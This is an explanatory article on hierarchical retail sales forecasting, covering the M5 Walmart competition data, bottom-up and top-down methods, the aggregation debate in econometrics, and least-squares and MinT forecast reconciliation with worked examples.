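# Hierarchical sales forecasting: sharing information across product and store levels

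## The sales hierarchy and the two uses of it

Hierarchical sales forecasting means predicting sales at several levels of detail at once, where the detailed figures add up to the broader ones. A supermarket chain knows how many units of each product each store sold each day. Summing over products gives each store's sales, summing over stores gives each product's sales across the chain, and summing over both gives the company total. Different decisions need forecasts at different levels of detail. Kolassa (2022), in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, gives three retail examples. Refilling a store's shelves requires a forecast per product, store and day; refilling a regional warehouse requires one per product, region and week; and planning a promotion requires one per brand and week for the whole chain.

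Forecasts that a company makes separately for each of these purposes almost never agree, and the most detailed series are so noisy that a model can learn little from any one of them. The hierarchy helps somewhat with both problems, but in quite different ways.

### The Walmart data

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, used in the M5, a 2020 competition to forecast sales at the American retailer Walmart. The M5 ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests, and was the fifth in a series of forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. Researchers still test new methods on the same data, as in *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (2026).

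*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a competition based on Walmart's daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, four in California, three in Texas and three in Wisconsin, over 1,969 days from January 2011 to June 2016. The products belong to seven departments, and the departments to three categories (Hobbies, Foods and Household). Entrants also got weekly selling prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with federal food benefits. They had to forecast sales for the last 28 days.

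Every product in every store makes 30,490 bottom-level series. Above them sit two separate trees. One runs from product to department to category, the other from store to state. Neither fits inside the other, since each department sells in every state and each state sells every department. The textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* calls such trees crossed, as opposed to nested, and the research literature usually speaks of grouped series. The M5 organisers scored every combination of the two, four depths of product detail by three of location, which makes twelve levels:

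| Number of series | All stores together | By state | By store |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products together | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| By category | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| By department | 7 | 21 | 70 |
| By product | 3,049 | 9,147 | 30,490 |

The cells add up to 42,840 series. A tin of soup sold in Texas adds one unit to one series in each cell, or twelve series in all. The company total can be split in several orders. One planner might split it into states, then stores, then departments within stores, while another might split it into categories, then departments, then stores. Both reach the same 30,490 series at the bottom.

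### The summing matrix and coherent forecasts

The smallest useful case is a company with two stores, A and B. Its hierarchy has three series, the total and the two stores, and two of them are bottom-level. Write $\mathbf{b}_t$ for the bottom-level sales on day $t$ and $\mathbf{y}_t$ for the sales at every level. Then

$$
\mathbf{y}_t = \begin{bmatrix} y_{\text{Total},t} \\ y_{A,t} \\ y_{B,t} \end{bmatrix}
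= \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} y_{A,t} \\ y_{B,t} \end{bmatrix}
= \mathbf{S}\,\mathbf{b}_t .
$$

$\mathbf{S}$ is the summing matrix. Its top row adds the two stores, and the rows below copy them. For the M5 it has 42,840 rows and 30,490 columns, and each column contains exactly twelve ones, because each bottom-level series feeds one series on each level. The matrix can also represent crossed trees, which a drawing of a single tree cannot, because the row for Texas and the row for a Foods department can both have a one in the same column.

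Suppose an analyst forecasts each series separately and gets 40 units for store A, 55 for store B and 100 for the total. These are base forecasts. They are not coherent, since the stores sum to 95, and a buyer who orders for the total will order five more units than the stores are forecast to sell. Forecasts are coherent if some set of bottom-level forecasts $\tilde{\mathbf{b}}$ generates them through the same matrix, $\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{S}\tilde{\mathbf{b}}$. The analyst could make them coherent by lowering the total to 95, by splitting the extra five between the stores, or by adjusting all three numbers a little. Only the last option uses every forecast, and the literature calls it reconciliation.

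The gap arises because the models are imperfect. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, point out that, given any set of information, the expected total equals the sum of the expected store sales. A forecaster who knew the true expected values of all three series, given the same information, would therefore have nothing to reconcile. In practice each model has its own errors, and usually each uses only the history of its own series.

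M5 entrants submitted forecasts for only the 30,490 bottom-level series, and the organisers summed these to get the higher-level forecasts, so every entry was coherent. Entrants could produce the bottom-level forecasts however they liked, including by starting from a forecast of the total.

### Local and global models

Forecasters also have to choose how many series each model learns from. A local model learns from one series and forecasts only that series, while a global model is a single function that learns from many series and forecasts all of them. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) identifies sample size as the weakness of the local approach. One sales history is short, and its days are not independent of each other, so even a simple model can fit the noise. Analysts compensate by adding seasonal patterns and holidays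 by hand, which does not scale to thousands of products. A global model of the M5's bottom level could in principle learn from about 58 million product-store-days (1,913 days of initial training data times 30,490 series), although many products went on sale late and have shorter histories.

In exchange, a global model has to use the same function for every series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that it can still match any set of local forecasts, even if the series are not alike. The function takes a series' past as its input, so it can return different forecasts for different pasts. It would fail only if two series had identical pasts and needed different forecasts, and a local method would then give both the same forecast too, because it would see the same data. The global function may, however, have to look further back to tell two series apart. The result shows that such a function exists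 in principle, but whether fitting a global model to real sales finds a good one is an empirical question.

### Why detail is noisy

If a product sells one unit a day on average in one store and customers arrive independently, its daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is then one unit, or 100% of average sales, and no forecast can remove this variation.

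Ten such stores with independent sales together sell an average of ten units a day with a variance of ten. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ units, about 32% of the mean. Highs in some stores partly cancel lows in others, so the relative noise falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of stores.

Independence does the work here, and real stores are not independent. A heatwave, a national advertising campaign or a payday moves them together. Suppose that each day a common factor multiplies expected sales in every store, and that this factor has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ around one. With $N$ stores that each sell $\lambda$ units on average, the relative standard deviation of the total is

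$$
\sqrt{\frac{1}{N\lambda} + \sigma^2}.
$$

The first term shrinks as stores are added, while the second stays the same. With $\sigma$ at 20%, the relative standard deviation is 102% for one store, so the common shock is nearly invisible there. It falls to 37% for ten stores and just over 20% for a thousand, where almost all of it comes from the shock. Movements that affect all stores at once are therefore easiest to see in aggregate sales, but if a forecaster fails to anticipate one, adding more stores does not reduce the relative error it causes.

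The same arithmetic applies to patterns a model could learn. Suppose the product sells 20% more on Saturdays, 1.2 units instead of 1. A year of data from one store contains 52 Saturdays, and their average has a standard error of about 0.15 units. The uplift of 0.2 is little more than one standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. Summed over ten stores, the uplift is two units and the standard error about 0.48, so the pattern is clear. *Forecasting hierarchies* notes that fitting a seasonal pattern to the detailed series can even make forecasts worse for this reason.

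Most of the M5's bottom level is sparser than this example. About 60% of the daily figures are zero, counting from each product's first sale, according to *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023). *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) sorts the series by how often sales occur and how much their size varies. About 73% are intermittent (infrequent sales of similar size), 18% are lumpy (infrequent sales of very uneven size) and only 6% are smooth. In data from the Ecuadorian grocer Corporación Favorita, intermittent and lumpy series together make up 60% instead of 91%. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2022) compared Walmart with Favorita and a large Greek supermarket chain and found only minor differences. But the gap in sparsity seems large enough to matter for methods that work at the bottom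 level, and M5 findings may carry over less well to retailers whose products sell every day.

### Measuring the error

With so many zeros, percentage errors are useless: they divide by actual sales. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, which divides instead by the average error of a naive forecast, "tomorrow will equal today", on past data. Take a series with $n$ past days and $h$ days to forecast. Let $\hat{y}_t$ be the forecast for day $t$, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$ its error, and $d_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$ the change in sales from the day before. Then

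$$
\text{MASE} = \frac{\bigl(|e_{n+1}| + \dots + |e_{n+h}|\bigr)/h}{\bigl(|d_2| + \dots + |d_n|\bigr)/(n-1)} .
$$

The M5 used a squared version, the root mean squared scaled error:

$$
\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bigl(e_{n+1}^2 + \dots + e_{n+h}^2\bigr)/h}{\bigl(d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2\bigr)/(n-1)}} .
$$

A score of one means the forecast's errors are as large as the naive forecast's past errors. For steady Poisson sales, the day-to-day differences have twice the variance of the sales, so even a forecaster who knew the true average exactly would score about $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, not zero. The organisers calculate the denominator from each product's first sale onward, so that the days without sales before a launch do not shrink it.

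The choice between absolute and squared errors matters a great deal for sparse series. The mean minimizes average squared error, while the median minimizes average absolute error. Raising a forecast slightly reduces the absolute error on days when sales are above it and increases the error on days when they are below, and these effects balance when half the days fall on each side. For example, a product with Poisson sales averaging half a unit a day sells nothing on 61% of days, so its median is zero. A forecast of zero has an average absolute error of 0.50, compared with 0.61 for a forecast of 0.5, the true mean. The average squared error is instead lower for the mean, at 0.50 compared with 0.75 for zero. Makridakis and colleagues chose squared errors to avoid rewarding forecasts near zero.

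Minimizing absolute error also conflicts with coherence. If ten independent stores each sell half a unit a day on average, the median for every store is zero, but the median of their total is five. The forecasts with the lowest absolute error at each level therefore do not add up, whereas means always do. Kolassa concludes that squared error, or a measure that increases with a weighted sum of squared errors, is the only sensible measure for coherent point forecasts unless the sales distributions are symmetric, which they are not at the product-store level.

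To get one number per entrant, the M5 combined the scores of all series into the weighted RMSSE:

$$
\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840} w_i \times \text{RMSSE}_i .
$$

The weight $w_i$ is proportional to the dollar sales of series $i$ over the last 28 days of the training data. Each level divides the same total Walmart sales in the dataset differently, so each gets a total weight of one twelfth. The organisers saw no reason to favour one level when no particular decision was at stake. As a result, the company total counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together, and the nine levels without individual products, 154 series in all, account for three quarters of the score. A method could therefore produce the best forecasts for stocking shelves and still rank well down the M5 table.

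### Adding up, and knowing what is alike

As an adding-up rule, the hierarchy is exact, because the total equals the sum of the stores every day by definition. The summing matrix encodes only these sums. Bananas and light bulbs both count toward the store total, however little they have in common. An analyst can fit a separate local model to each of the 42,840 series and then reconcile the forecasts without considering which products behave alike.

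The hierarchy suggests which sales series are likely to behave alike. Two products in one department, or one product in two stores, probably share a weekly rhythm or a response to holidays. Using that assumption to share information between series is called pooling, and it doesn't require forecasts to add up across levels. *Forecasting hierarchies* describes a common form of pooling, in which the analyst estimates a seasonal pattern for a whole product group and applies it to each member, even when nobody wants a forecast for the group. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) describes an M5 entry that applied sales patterns from the store-department level to individual products. The assumption can be wrong. For example, a store among offices may be quiet on Saturdays when other stores are busy, and a pattern borrowed from them will then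 make its forecasts worse.

Research has also tended to keep the two uses separate. Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* that applied studies pooling information, such as those on sales transactions and electricity demand, have not examined accuracy for the aggregates. They also note that reconciliation usually happens after the models are fitted and leaves their parameters unchanged. The two uses do overlap in places, since a reconciled store forecast includes some information from the forecast of the total.

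The best groups for each purpose may differ too. If a retailer splits fruit into organic and conventional before splitting it by kind, organic and conventional bananas end up in separate branches, although they probably share a seasonal pattern. *Forecasting hierarchies* suggests building a separate hierarchy for forecasting in such cases. The analyst can then group the two kinds of banana to estimate their seasonal pattern, while the finance department still adds up organic fruit.

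## Forecasting at one level, then adding up or splitting down

The simplest way to get coherent forecasts is to forecast a single level and calculate the others from it. In bottom-up forecasting, the analyst forecasts every bottom-level series and adds up the results. In top-down forecasting, the analyst forecasts only the company total and allocates a share of it to each bottom-level series. Middle-out forecasting starts from a level in between, such as departments within stores, then adds up to get the higher levels and splits down to get the lower ones.

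One formula covers all three:

$$
\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{S}\,\mathbf{G}\,\hat{\mathbf{y}} .
$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the list of base forecasts, $\tilde{\mathbf{y}}$ the list of coherent ones and $\mathbf{S}$ the summing matrix. $\mathbf{G}$ has a row for each bottom-level series and a column for every series in the hierarchy. It turns the base forecasts into bottom-level forecasts, which $\mathbf{S}$ then adds up, so the result is coherent whatever numbers $\mathbf{G}$ contains. For the company with two stores,

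$$
\mathbf{G}_{\text{bottom-up}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix},
\qquad
\mathbf{G}_{\text{top-down}} = \begin{bmatrix} p_A & 0 & 0 \\ p_B & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},
\qquad p_A + p_B = 1 .
$$

The earlier base forecasts were 100 units for the total, 40 for store A and 55 for store B. Bottom-up keeps the 40 and 55 and replaces the total with 95. Top-down with shares of 40% and 60% keeps the 100 and gives the stores 40 and 60. A column of zeros means that the corresponding forecast has no influence, so bottom-up does not use the forecast of the total and top-down does not use those of the stores.

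Middle-out needs at least three levels. Suppose each store sells two products, and list the seven series as the total, A, B, A1, A2, B1 and B2. To forecast the stores and split each one between its products, the analyst uses

$$
\mathbf{G}_{\text{middle-out}} = \begin{bmatrix}
0 & p_1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\
0 & p_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\
0 & 0 & q_1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\
0 & 0 & q_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0
\end{bmatrix},
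$$

where $p_1 + p_2 = 1$ and $q_1 + q_2 = 1$. Only the two store columns contain anything.

### Setting the shares

Top-down forecasting replaces thousands of sales forecasts with thousands of shares, which are themselves forecasts. OTexts' *Further reading*, a reading list in an online textbook, recommends Gross and Sohl (1990), *Disaggregation methods to expedite product line forecasting*, as an introduction. As "expedite" in the title suggests, the practical appeal is speed, since the analyst has to build and check only one model.

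Two common rules use past sales. With $y_{j,t}$ for the sales of series $j$ on day $t$, and $y_t$ for the total, they are

$$
p_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{y_{j,t}}{y_t}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
p_j = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_{j,t}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t} .
$$

The formula on the left is the average of the historical shares, and the one on the right is the share of the historical averages. They differ when a store's share changes with the chain's total sales. If a store sells 5 of the chain's 10 units on a quiet day and 81 of 90 on a busy one, its average share is 70%, because both days count equally. Its share of average sales is 86%, because the busy day counts for more.

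The analyst must also decide how much sales history to use when estimating shares. *Forecasting hierarchies* presents this as a choice between stability and responsiveness, and gives shoe sizes as a case where shares hardly change over time. Shares based on recent sales adapt faster but are noisier. If a product's daily sales in a store follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of one unit, it sells about 28 units in four weeks, with a standard deviation of 5.3, so its estimated share is typically off by about 19%. With a year of data, the error is about 5%, provided that the true share has not changed during that year.

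Under a third rule, the analyst also forecasts the detailed series and divides the total in proportion to those forecasts. If the base forecasts are 40 for store A, 55 for store B and 100 for the total, store A gets 40/95 of the total, or 42.1 units, and store B gets 57.9. The shares can then differ between weekdays and weekends, but $\mathbf{G}$ is no longer a fixed matrix, since its entries depend on the base forecasts. The analyst also has to build all the detailed models that top-down forecasting was supposed to make unnecessary.

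### How each approach fails

Bottom-up forecasting fails when many items have small forecast errors in the same direction. Suppose fifty items each sell one unit a day on average and the forecast for each is 0.9. The forecast for the group is then five units short every day. An analyst who checks the items one by one will probably miss this, because after four weeks the average error of a single item has a standard error of 0.19 units, almost twice the bias. For the group, if the items sell independently, the standard error is 1.3 units, so a shortfall of five is easy to detect. Random errors partly cancel in a sum, but a shared bias grows in proportion to the number of items. According to *Reconciliation of M5 hierarchy with mixed-type forecasts*, a worked example in the programming language R that uses the Walmart data, forecasts of series that count small numbers of units are usually biased,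 and their sum tends to be strongly biased.

Top-down forecasting can get the total right and still get every product wrong. Suppose two products used to split sales 60/40, but customers now buy them equally. Splitting a perfect forecast of 100 units by the old shares gives 60 and 40 instead of 50 each. The store ends up with ten units too many of one product and runs out of the other, and checking the total forecast would not reveal the error.

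Middle-out forecasting can introduce errors both when splitting down and when adding up. A promotion of 20% off a whole brand is easy to model at brand level, because the same discount applies to every product. Suppose two flavours normally sell 100 units each, and the analyst correctly forecasts that the promotion will raise brand sales from 200 to 260. Splitting this forecast by their usual equal shares gives each flavour 130. If one flavour actually rises to 150 and the other to 110, both forecasts are wrong by 20. Any bias in the brand forecasts also accumulates when they are added up to the total.

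*Forecasting hierarchies* compares bottom-up with top-down on three simulated products, one with a trend, one with a yearly season and one with neither. The average absolute errors over a year left out for testing were:

| | Product with trend | Product with season | Product with neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 178 | 65 | 122 | 340 |
| Top-down | 203 | 150 | 168 | 206 |

Trend and seasonality were too faint in the total for the software to detect, so it chose a flat forecast, which top-down splitting passed on to every product. The bottom-up models found both patterns but extended the trend too far, and this one error made their forecast of the total inaccurate. The product series were designed to differ, which favours bottom-up forecasting at the product level. According to the chapter, top-down forecasting may do better when the detailed series share a similar but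 weak signal.

### Does aggregation lose information?

Economists debated a version of this choice decades before retailers had the computing power to try it at scale. They asked whether to predict an aggregate, such as total investment, from one equation for the aggregate or from separate equations for its parts.

Nobody disputes that store figures contain information that is lost when they are added into a total. A forecaster who knew how each store's sales really behave could therefore predict the total at least as well from the store figures as from past totals alone. The case for using detailed data also depends on equations estimated from real data coming close enough to that ideal, and the two sides disagreed about whether they do.

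Grunfeld and Griliches (1960), in *Is aggregation necessarily bad?*, presented two cases in which an equation for the aggregate explained more than the equations for its parts. Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, recounts that this contradicted a theorem by the econometrician Henri Theil, and that Grunfeld and Griliches spent much of their paper trying to explain why. This can happen when the detailed equations leave something out. An equation for the total can respond to a change in demand that affects every store, while each store's equation, fitted to noisier data, hardly reacts, so the store forecasts all miss in the same direction.

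Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, extended Grunfeld and Griliches's criterion for choosing between the two kinds of equation to allow for such shared errors. If the errors for two stores each have a variance of 9, their sum has a variance of 18 when they are independent and 27 when their correlation is 0.5. A direct equation for the total with an error variance of 22 would be less accurate than the store equations in the first case and more accurate in the second.

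The opposing side had a good example of how adding up loses information. Suppose a chain cuts a product's price in five stores this week and in five similar stores next week. The average price across the chain stays the same, and so do total sales, so the totals don't show how customers respond to price, though the store data do. Grouping the stores that cut prices in the same week preserves the effect, so the loss depends on which stores are grouped as well as how many. Feige and Watts (1972), in *An Investigation of the Consequences of Partial Aggregation of Micro-Economic Data*, measured such losses with accounts from nearly 5,400 American banks, using seven rules for ordering the banks before grouping them, three degrees of aggregation and twenty regression models.

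Orcutt, Watts and Edwards (1968) also favor detailed data in *Data Aggregation and Information Loss*. The follow-up paper, *Should Aggregate Prior to Estimation Be the Rule?* (1969), addresses a "nagging concern" that if the units behave differently, it may make no sense to pool them and treat them as one sample. Using a simulation, the paper concludes that detailed data remain important even then.

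The worry about pooling shows that the two sides were comparing somewhat different things. Grunfeld and Griliches compared one aggregate equation with a separate equation for each part, which is similar to comparing top-down forecasting with bottom-up forecasting from local models. Orcutt's side had in mind a single relationship estimated from many units at once, which is closer to a global model. Both sides could be right, because detailed data can hold more information even when separate models for each series fail to extract it. The evidence from Grunfeld and Griliches also concerns how well equations explain data, and an equation that fits past data better may still forecast worse.

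### Can top-down forecasts be unbiased?

A forecast is unbiased if its errors average zero, given what was known when the analyst made it. Nguyen and colleagues show that top-down forecasts can be unbiased, although many papers on hierarchical forecasting state that they never can be, even when the base forecasts are.

The claim depends on the condition $\mathbf{SGS} = \mathbf{S}$, under which the procedure leaves forecasts that already add up unchanged. Bottom-up forecasting satisfies this condition, but top-down forecasting never does when there are two or more bottom-level series. For example, splitting a total of 100 by shares of 60% and 40% changes bottom-level forecasts of 50 and 50 into 60 and 40. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman had stated in 2019 that unbiased base forecasts stay unbiased if and only if the condition holds.

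To see where the "only if" breaks down, write $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ for the expected bottom-level sales given the history. Unbiased base forecasts average $\mathbf{S}\boldsymbol{\beta}$, so the final forecasts average $\mathbf{SGS}\boldsymbol{\beta}$. These are unbiased if

$$
\mathbf{SGS}\boldsymbol{\beta} = \mathbf{S}\boldsymbol{\beta} .
$$

If $\mathbf{SGS} = \mathbf{S}$, this holds for every possible $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. But it needs to hold only for values of $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ that can actually occur.

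In the counterexample, each of two stores has sales equal to $1 + 0.8f_t$ plus its own random noise, where $f_t$ is a common level of demand that drifts over time. Actual sales differ between the stores, but expected sales are always equal. If each store's expected sales tomorrow are 1.4 units, an unbiased forecast of the total averages 2.8, and a 50/50 split correctly gives each store an average of 1.4. The same holds on any other day, although $\mathbf{SGS}$ does not equal $\mathbf{S}$. The split would be wrong if expected sales were 60 units at one store and 40 at the other, but that never happens in this example.

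Fixed shares give unbiased forecasts for every store only if each store's expected share of the total stays constant and the analyst has the shares right. If the second store's sales were $2 + 0.8f_t$, its share would fall whenever common demand rose, and no fixed split would give unbiased forecasts. A price cut in one store can also change the shares. For most retailers, then, top-down forecasts with fixed shares will be biased for individual products at least some of the time, because of how their sales behave and not because the method is always biased.

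A weaker kind of unbiasedness, in which errors average zero over all days, is easier to get. In a stable market, splitting a forecast by share of average sales achieves it, even if the split gives a store near offices too much every Saturday and too little every Tuesday.

### The same models in both directions

Makridakis and colleagues, who organised the M5 competition, ran the same forecasting models both bottom-up and top-down as benchmarks for the entrants. One was exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past sales that favours recent days and can include a trend and a weekly pattern. Another was ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. Software automatically chose the best version of each model. For the bottom-up benchmarks, they fitted a model to each of the 30,490 product-store series. For the top-down ones, they fitted a single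 model to the company total and split the forecast by each series' share of sales over the last 28 days of training data.

The table gives the weighted RMSSE, where lower is better. It also includes Croston's method, a standard technique for intermittent series that forecasts the size of a sale and the gap between sales separately, then divides the size by the gap.

| Benchmark | Company total | Stores | Product-stores | Average of all twelve levels |
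|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, bottom-up | 0.426 | 0.580 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| Exponential smoothing, top-down | 0.470 | 0.664 | 0.915 | 0.720 |
| Average of these two forecasts | 0.444 | 0.598 | 0.905 | 0.682 |
| Exponential smoothing, top-down, with calendar data | 0.350 | 0.627 | 0.917 | 0.679 |
| ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.829 | 0.870 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| ARIMA, top-down | 0.615 | 0.753 | 0.910 | 0.796 |
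| Croston's method, bottom-up | 0.900 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

With exponential smoothing, bottom-up beat Croston's method by about 30% and top-down beat it by about 25%. Most of that margin has little to do with the hierarchy, because supermarket sales have a strong weekly pattern that Croston's method doesn't model. Bottom-up beat top-down by about 7%.

Surprisingly, the two methods had exactly the same accuracy for individual products in individual stores, where top-down used one model of the whole company and a table of recent shares, and bottom-up used 30,490 separate models. Bottom-up was more accurate at every other level, including the company total, where the top-down forecast is a direct forecast and doesn't use the shares. At store level, the shares probably account for some of the gap, because a fixed share gives every store the same weekly pattern as the whole company.

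Averaging the bottom-up and top-down forecasts keeps them coherent, and the averaged forecasts scored better than either method for individual products, whether by store, by state or for the whole chain. They did not beat bottom-up on the overall score, because the nine broader levels make up three quarters of that score and top-down was worse than bottom-up on all of them. On a ranking that counts every series equally, the averaged forecasts ranked ahead of both methods.

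Adding information about the total made a larger difference there than the choice between top-down and bottom-up forecasting did. When the organisers gave the top-down model two calendar variables, the number of states allowing purchases with food benefits that day and whether the day had a special event, its score on the company total improved from 0.470 to 0.350. They did not test a bottom-up model with the same variables, so it is unclear how much of that advantage comes from forecasting top-down.

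With ARIMA the order reversed, and top-down was well ahead. On the company total, the summed ARIMA forecasts scored 0.829, worse than the 0.560 from repeating the sales of the same weekday a week earlier. The software probably found no weekly pattern in most of the sparse series and left it out, so the sum lacked it too. Exponential smoothing seems to have picked up enough of the pattern in the bottom-level series for it to appear in the sum.

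The bottom-up advantage does not carry over to other data, even for exponential smoothing. Nguyen and colleagues used exponential smoothing to forecast monthly nights away from home by Australian travellers in 77 regions. Summing the regional forecasts gave a mean squared error for the whole country 34% higher than forecasting the national total directly, averaged over horizons of one to twelve months. Their test moved the starting date forward month by month for about twelve years, whereas the M5 scores for the company total come from one series over a single 28-day period. The Walmart result for the company total is therefore much less secure than the Australian one, although it is the one about retail.

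## Reconciling forecasts made at every level

Bottom-up forecasting uses only the base forecasts at the bottom level, and top-down forecasting with fixed shares uses only the base forecast of the total. In reconciliation, the analyst forecasts every series at every level, then looks for the coherent forecasts that differ from these base forecasts as little as possible.

### The closest coherent forecasts

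Suppose a company with two stores has base forecasts of 100 units for the total, 50 for store A and 40 for store B. The stores add up to 90, so there is a gap of 10. Any coherent set of forecasts has the form $\mathbf{S}\mathbf{b}$ for some pair of store forecasts $\mathbf{b}$. Least-squares reconciliation chooses the pair that minimizes the sum of squared changes to the base forecasts:

$$
\|\hat{\mathbf{y}} - \mathbf{S}\mathbf{b}\|^2 = (100 - b_A - b_B)^2 + (50 - b_A)^2 + (40 - b_B)^2 .
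$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives $2b_A + b_B = 150$ and $b_A + 2b_B = 140$. The solution is 53.33 units for store A and 43.33 for store B, which add up to 96.67. Each of the three forecasts has moved by a third of the gap. For any hierarchy, the same calculation gives

$$
\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{S}(\mathbf{S}'\mathbf{S})^{-1}\mathbf{S}'\hat{\mathbf{y}},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\mathbf{G} = (\mathbf{S}'\mathbf{S})^{-1}\mathbf{S}' = \frac{1}{3}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}
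$$

for the two stores. The top row of $\mathbf{G}$ turns store A's forecast into $(100 + 2 \times 50 - 40)/3$. This is two thirds of A's own forecast of 50 plus one third of 60, the amount left for A after subtracting B's forecast from the total. Nguyen and colleagues note that least-squares reconciliation always averages direct and indirect forecasts in this way.

The weights depend only on the shape of the hierarchy. With $N$ stores under one total, reconciliation moves every forecast by $1/(N+1)$ of the gap between the total forecast and the sum of the store forecasts. If ten store forecasts sum to ten units less than the total forecast, each store's forecast rises by 0.91 units, whether the store sells five units a day or five thousand.

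Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues (2011) derived this formula by regression in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*. They wrote the base forecasts as $\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{S}\boldsymbol{\beta} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is the unknown expected sales of the bottom-level series. The best estimate of $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ would give more weight to forecasts with smaller errors, but this requires the covariance matrix of $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, which is hard to obtain for thousands of series. They therefore assumed that the errors add up across levels in the same way as sales, which makes the weighted estimate equal to the unweighted one, whatever the variances at the bottom level.

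If the assumption held exactly, there would be nothing to reconcile, because base forecasts whose errors add up must add up themselves. Hyndman and colleagues call it approximately true for any reasonable set of base forecasts. It is safer to treat the formula as a neutral default. Nguyen and colleagues recommend it for forecasters who have no record of their base forecasts' accuracy.

The idea is older than retail forecasting. In 1942, Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade used measures of reliability to adjust estimates of Britain's national accounts, whose parts should balance but never do exactly. Nguyen and colleagues point out that economists never learn the true values of national accounts, whereas a retailer learns its actual sales soon after each forecast. The retailer can therefore measure how reliable each forecast was.

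### Weighting by past accuracy

Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Through Trace Minimization*, replaced the regression errors, which nobody can observe, with the errors of the base forecasts, $\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}$. Let $\mathbf{W}$ be the covariance matrix of these errors. If $\mathbf{SGS} = \mathbf{S}$, the errors of the reconciled forecasts have covariance matrix $\mathbf{SGWG}'\mathbf{S}'$. The trace of this matrix, the sum of its diagonal, is the total error variance over all series. Minimum trace reconciliation, or MinT, uses the $\mathbf{G}$ that makes this total as small as possible:

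$$
\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{S}(\mathbf{S}'\mathbf{W}^{-1}\mathbf{S})^{-1}\mathbf{S}'\mathbf{W}^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{y}} .
$$

MinT also chooses the coherent forecasts closest to the base forecasts, but it gives more weight to changes in accurate forecasts than to equal changes in inaccurate ones. If all errors have the same variance and are uncorrelated, MinT reduces to the least-squares formula.

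An equivalent form makes the adjustment easier to see. Write each adding-up rule as a row of a matrix $\mathbf{A}$, so that $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{0}$ for actual sales. The two stores need one rule, total minus A minus B equals zero, so $\mathbf{A} = [1 \;\; {-1} \;\; {-1}]$. Then

$$
\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \hat{\mathbf{y}} - \mathbf{W}\mathbf{A}'(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{A}')^{-1}\mathbf{A}\hat{\mathbf{y}} .
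$$

Here $\mathbf{A}\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the gap of 10. Suppose the errors are uncorrelated, with variances of 12 for the total and 4 for each store. Then $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{A}' = 12 + 4 + 4 = 20$, and reconciliation divides the gap among the forecasts in proportion to their error variances. The total falls by $10 \times 12/20 = 6$ to 94, and the stores rise by $10 \times 4/20 = 2$ each, to 52 and 42.

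If these variances are right and the base forecasts are unbiased, the error variances after each kind of adjustment are:

| | Forecasts (total, A, B) | Error variance, total | Error variance, each store | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 100, 50, 40 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Bottom-up | 90, 50, 40 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Least squares | 96.67, 53.33, 43.33 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| MinT | 94, 52, 42 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 11.2 |

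The store forecasts improve even though they were already the most accurate, because the forecast of the total is a separate, noisier estimate of the same sales.

Covariances can change this result. Suppose the error of the total equals the sum of the two store errors plus independent noise with variance 4. The three variances are still 12, 4 and 4, but the forecast of the total now adds no information to the store forecasts. MinT then gives 90, 50 and 40, the same as bottom-up forecasting. An analyst who used only the variances would have moved the stores to 52 and 42 for no benefit.

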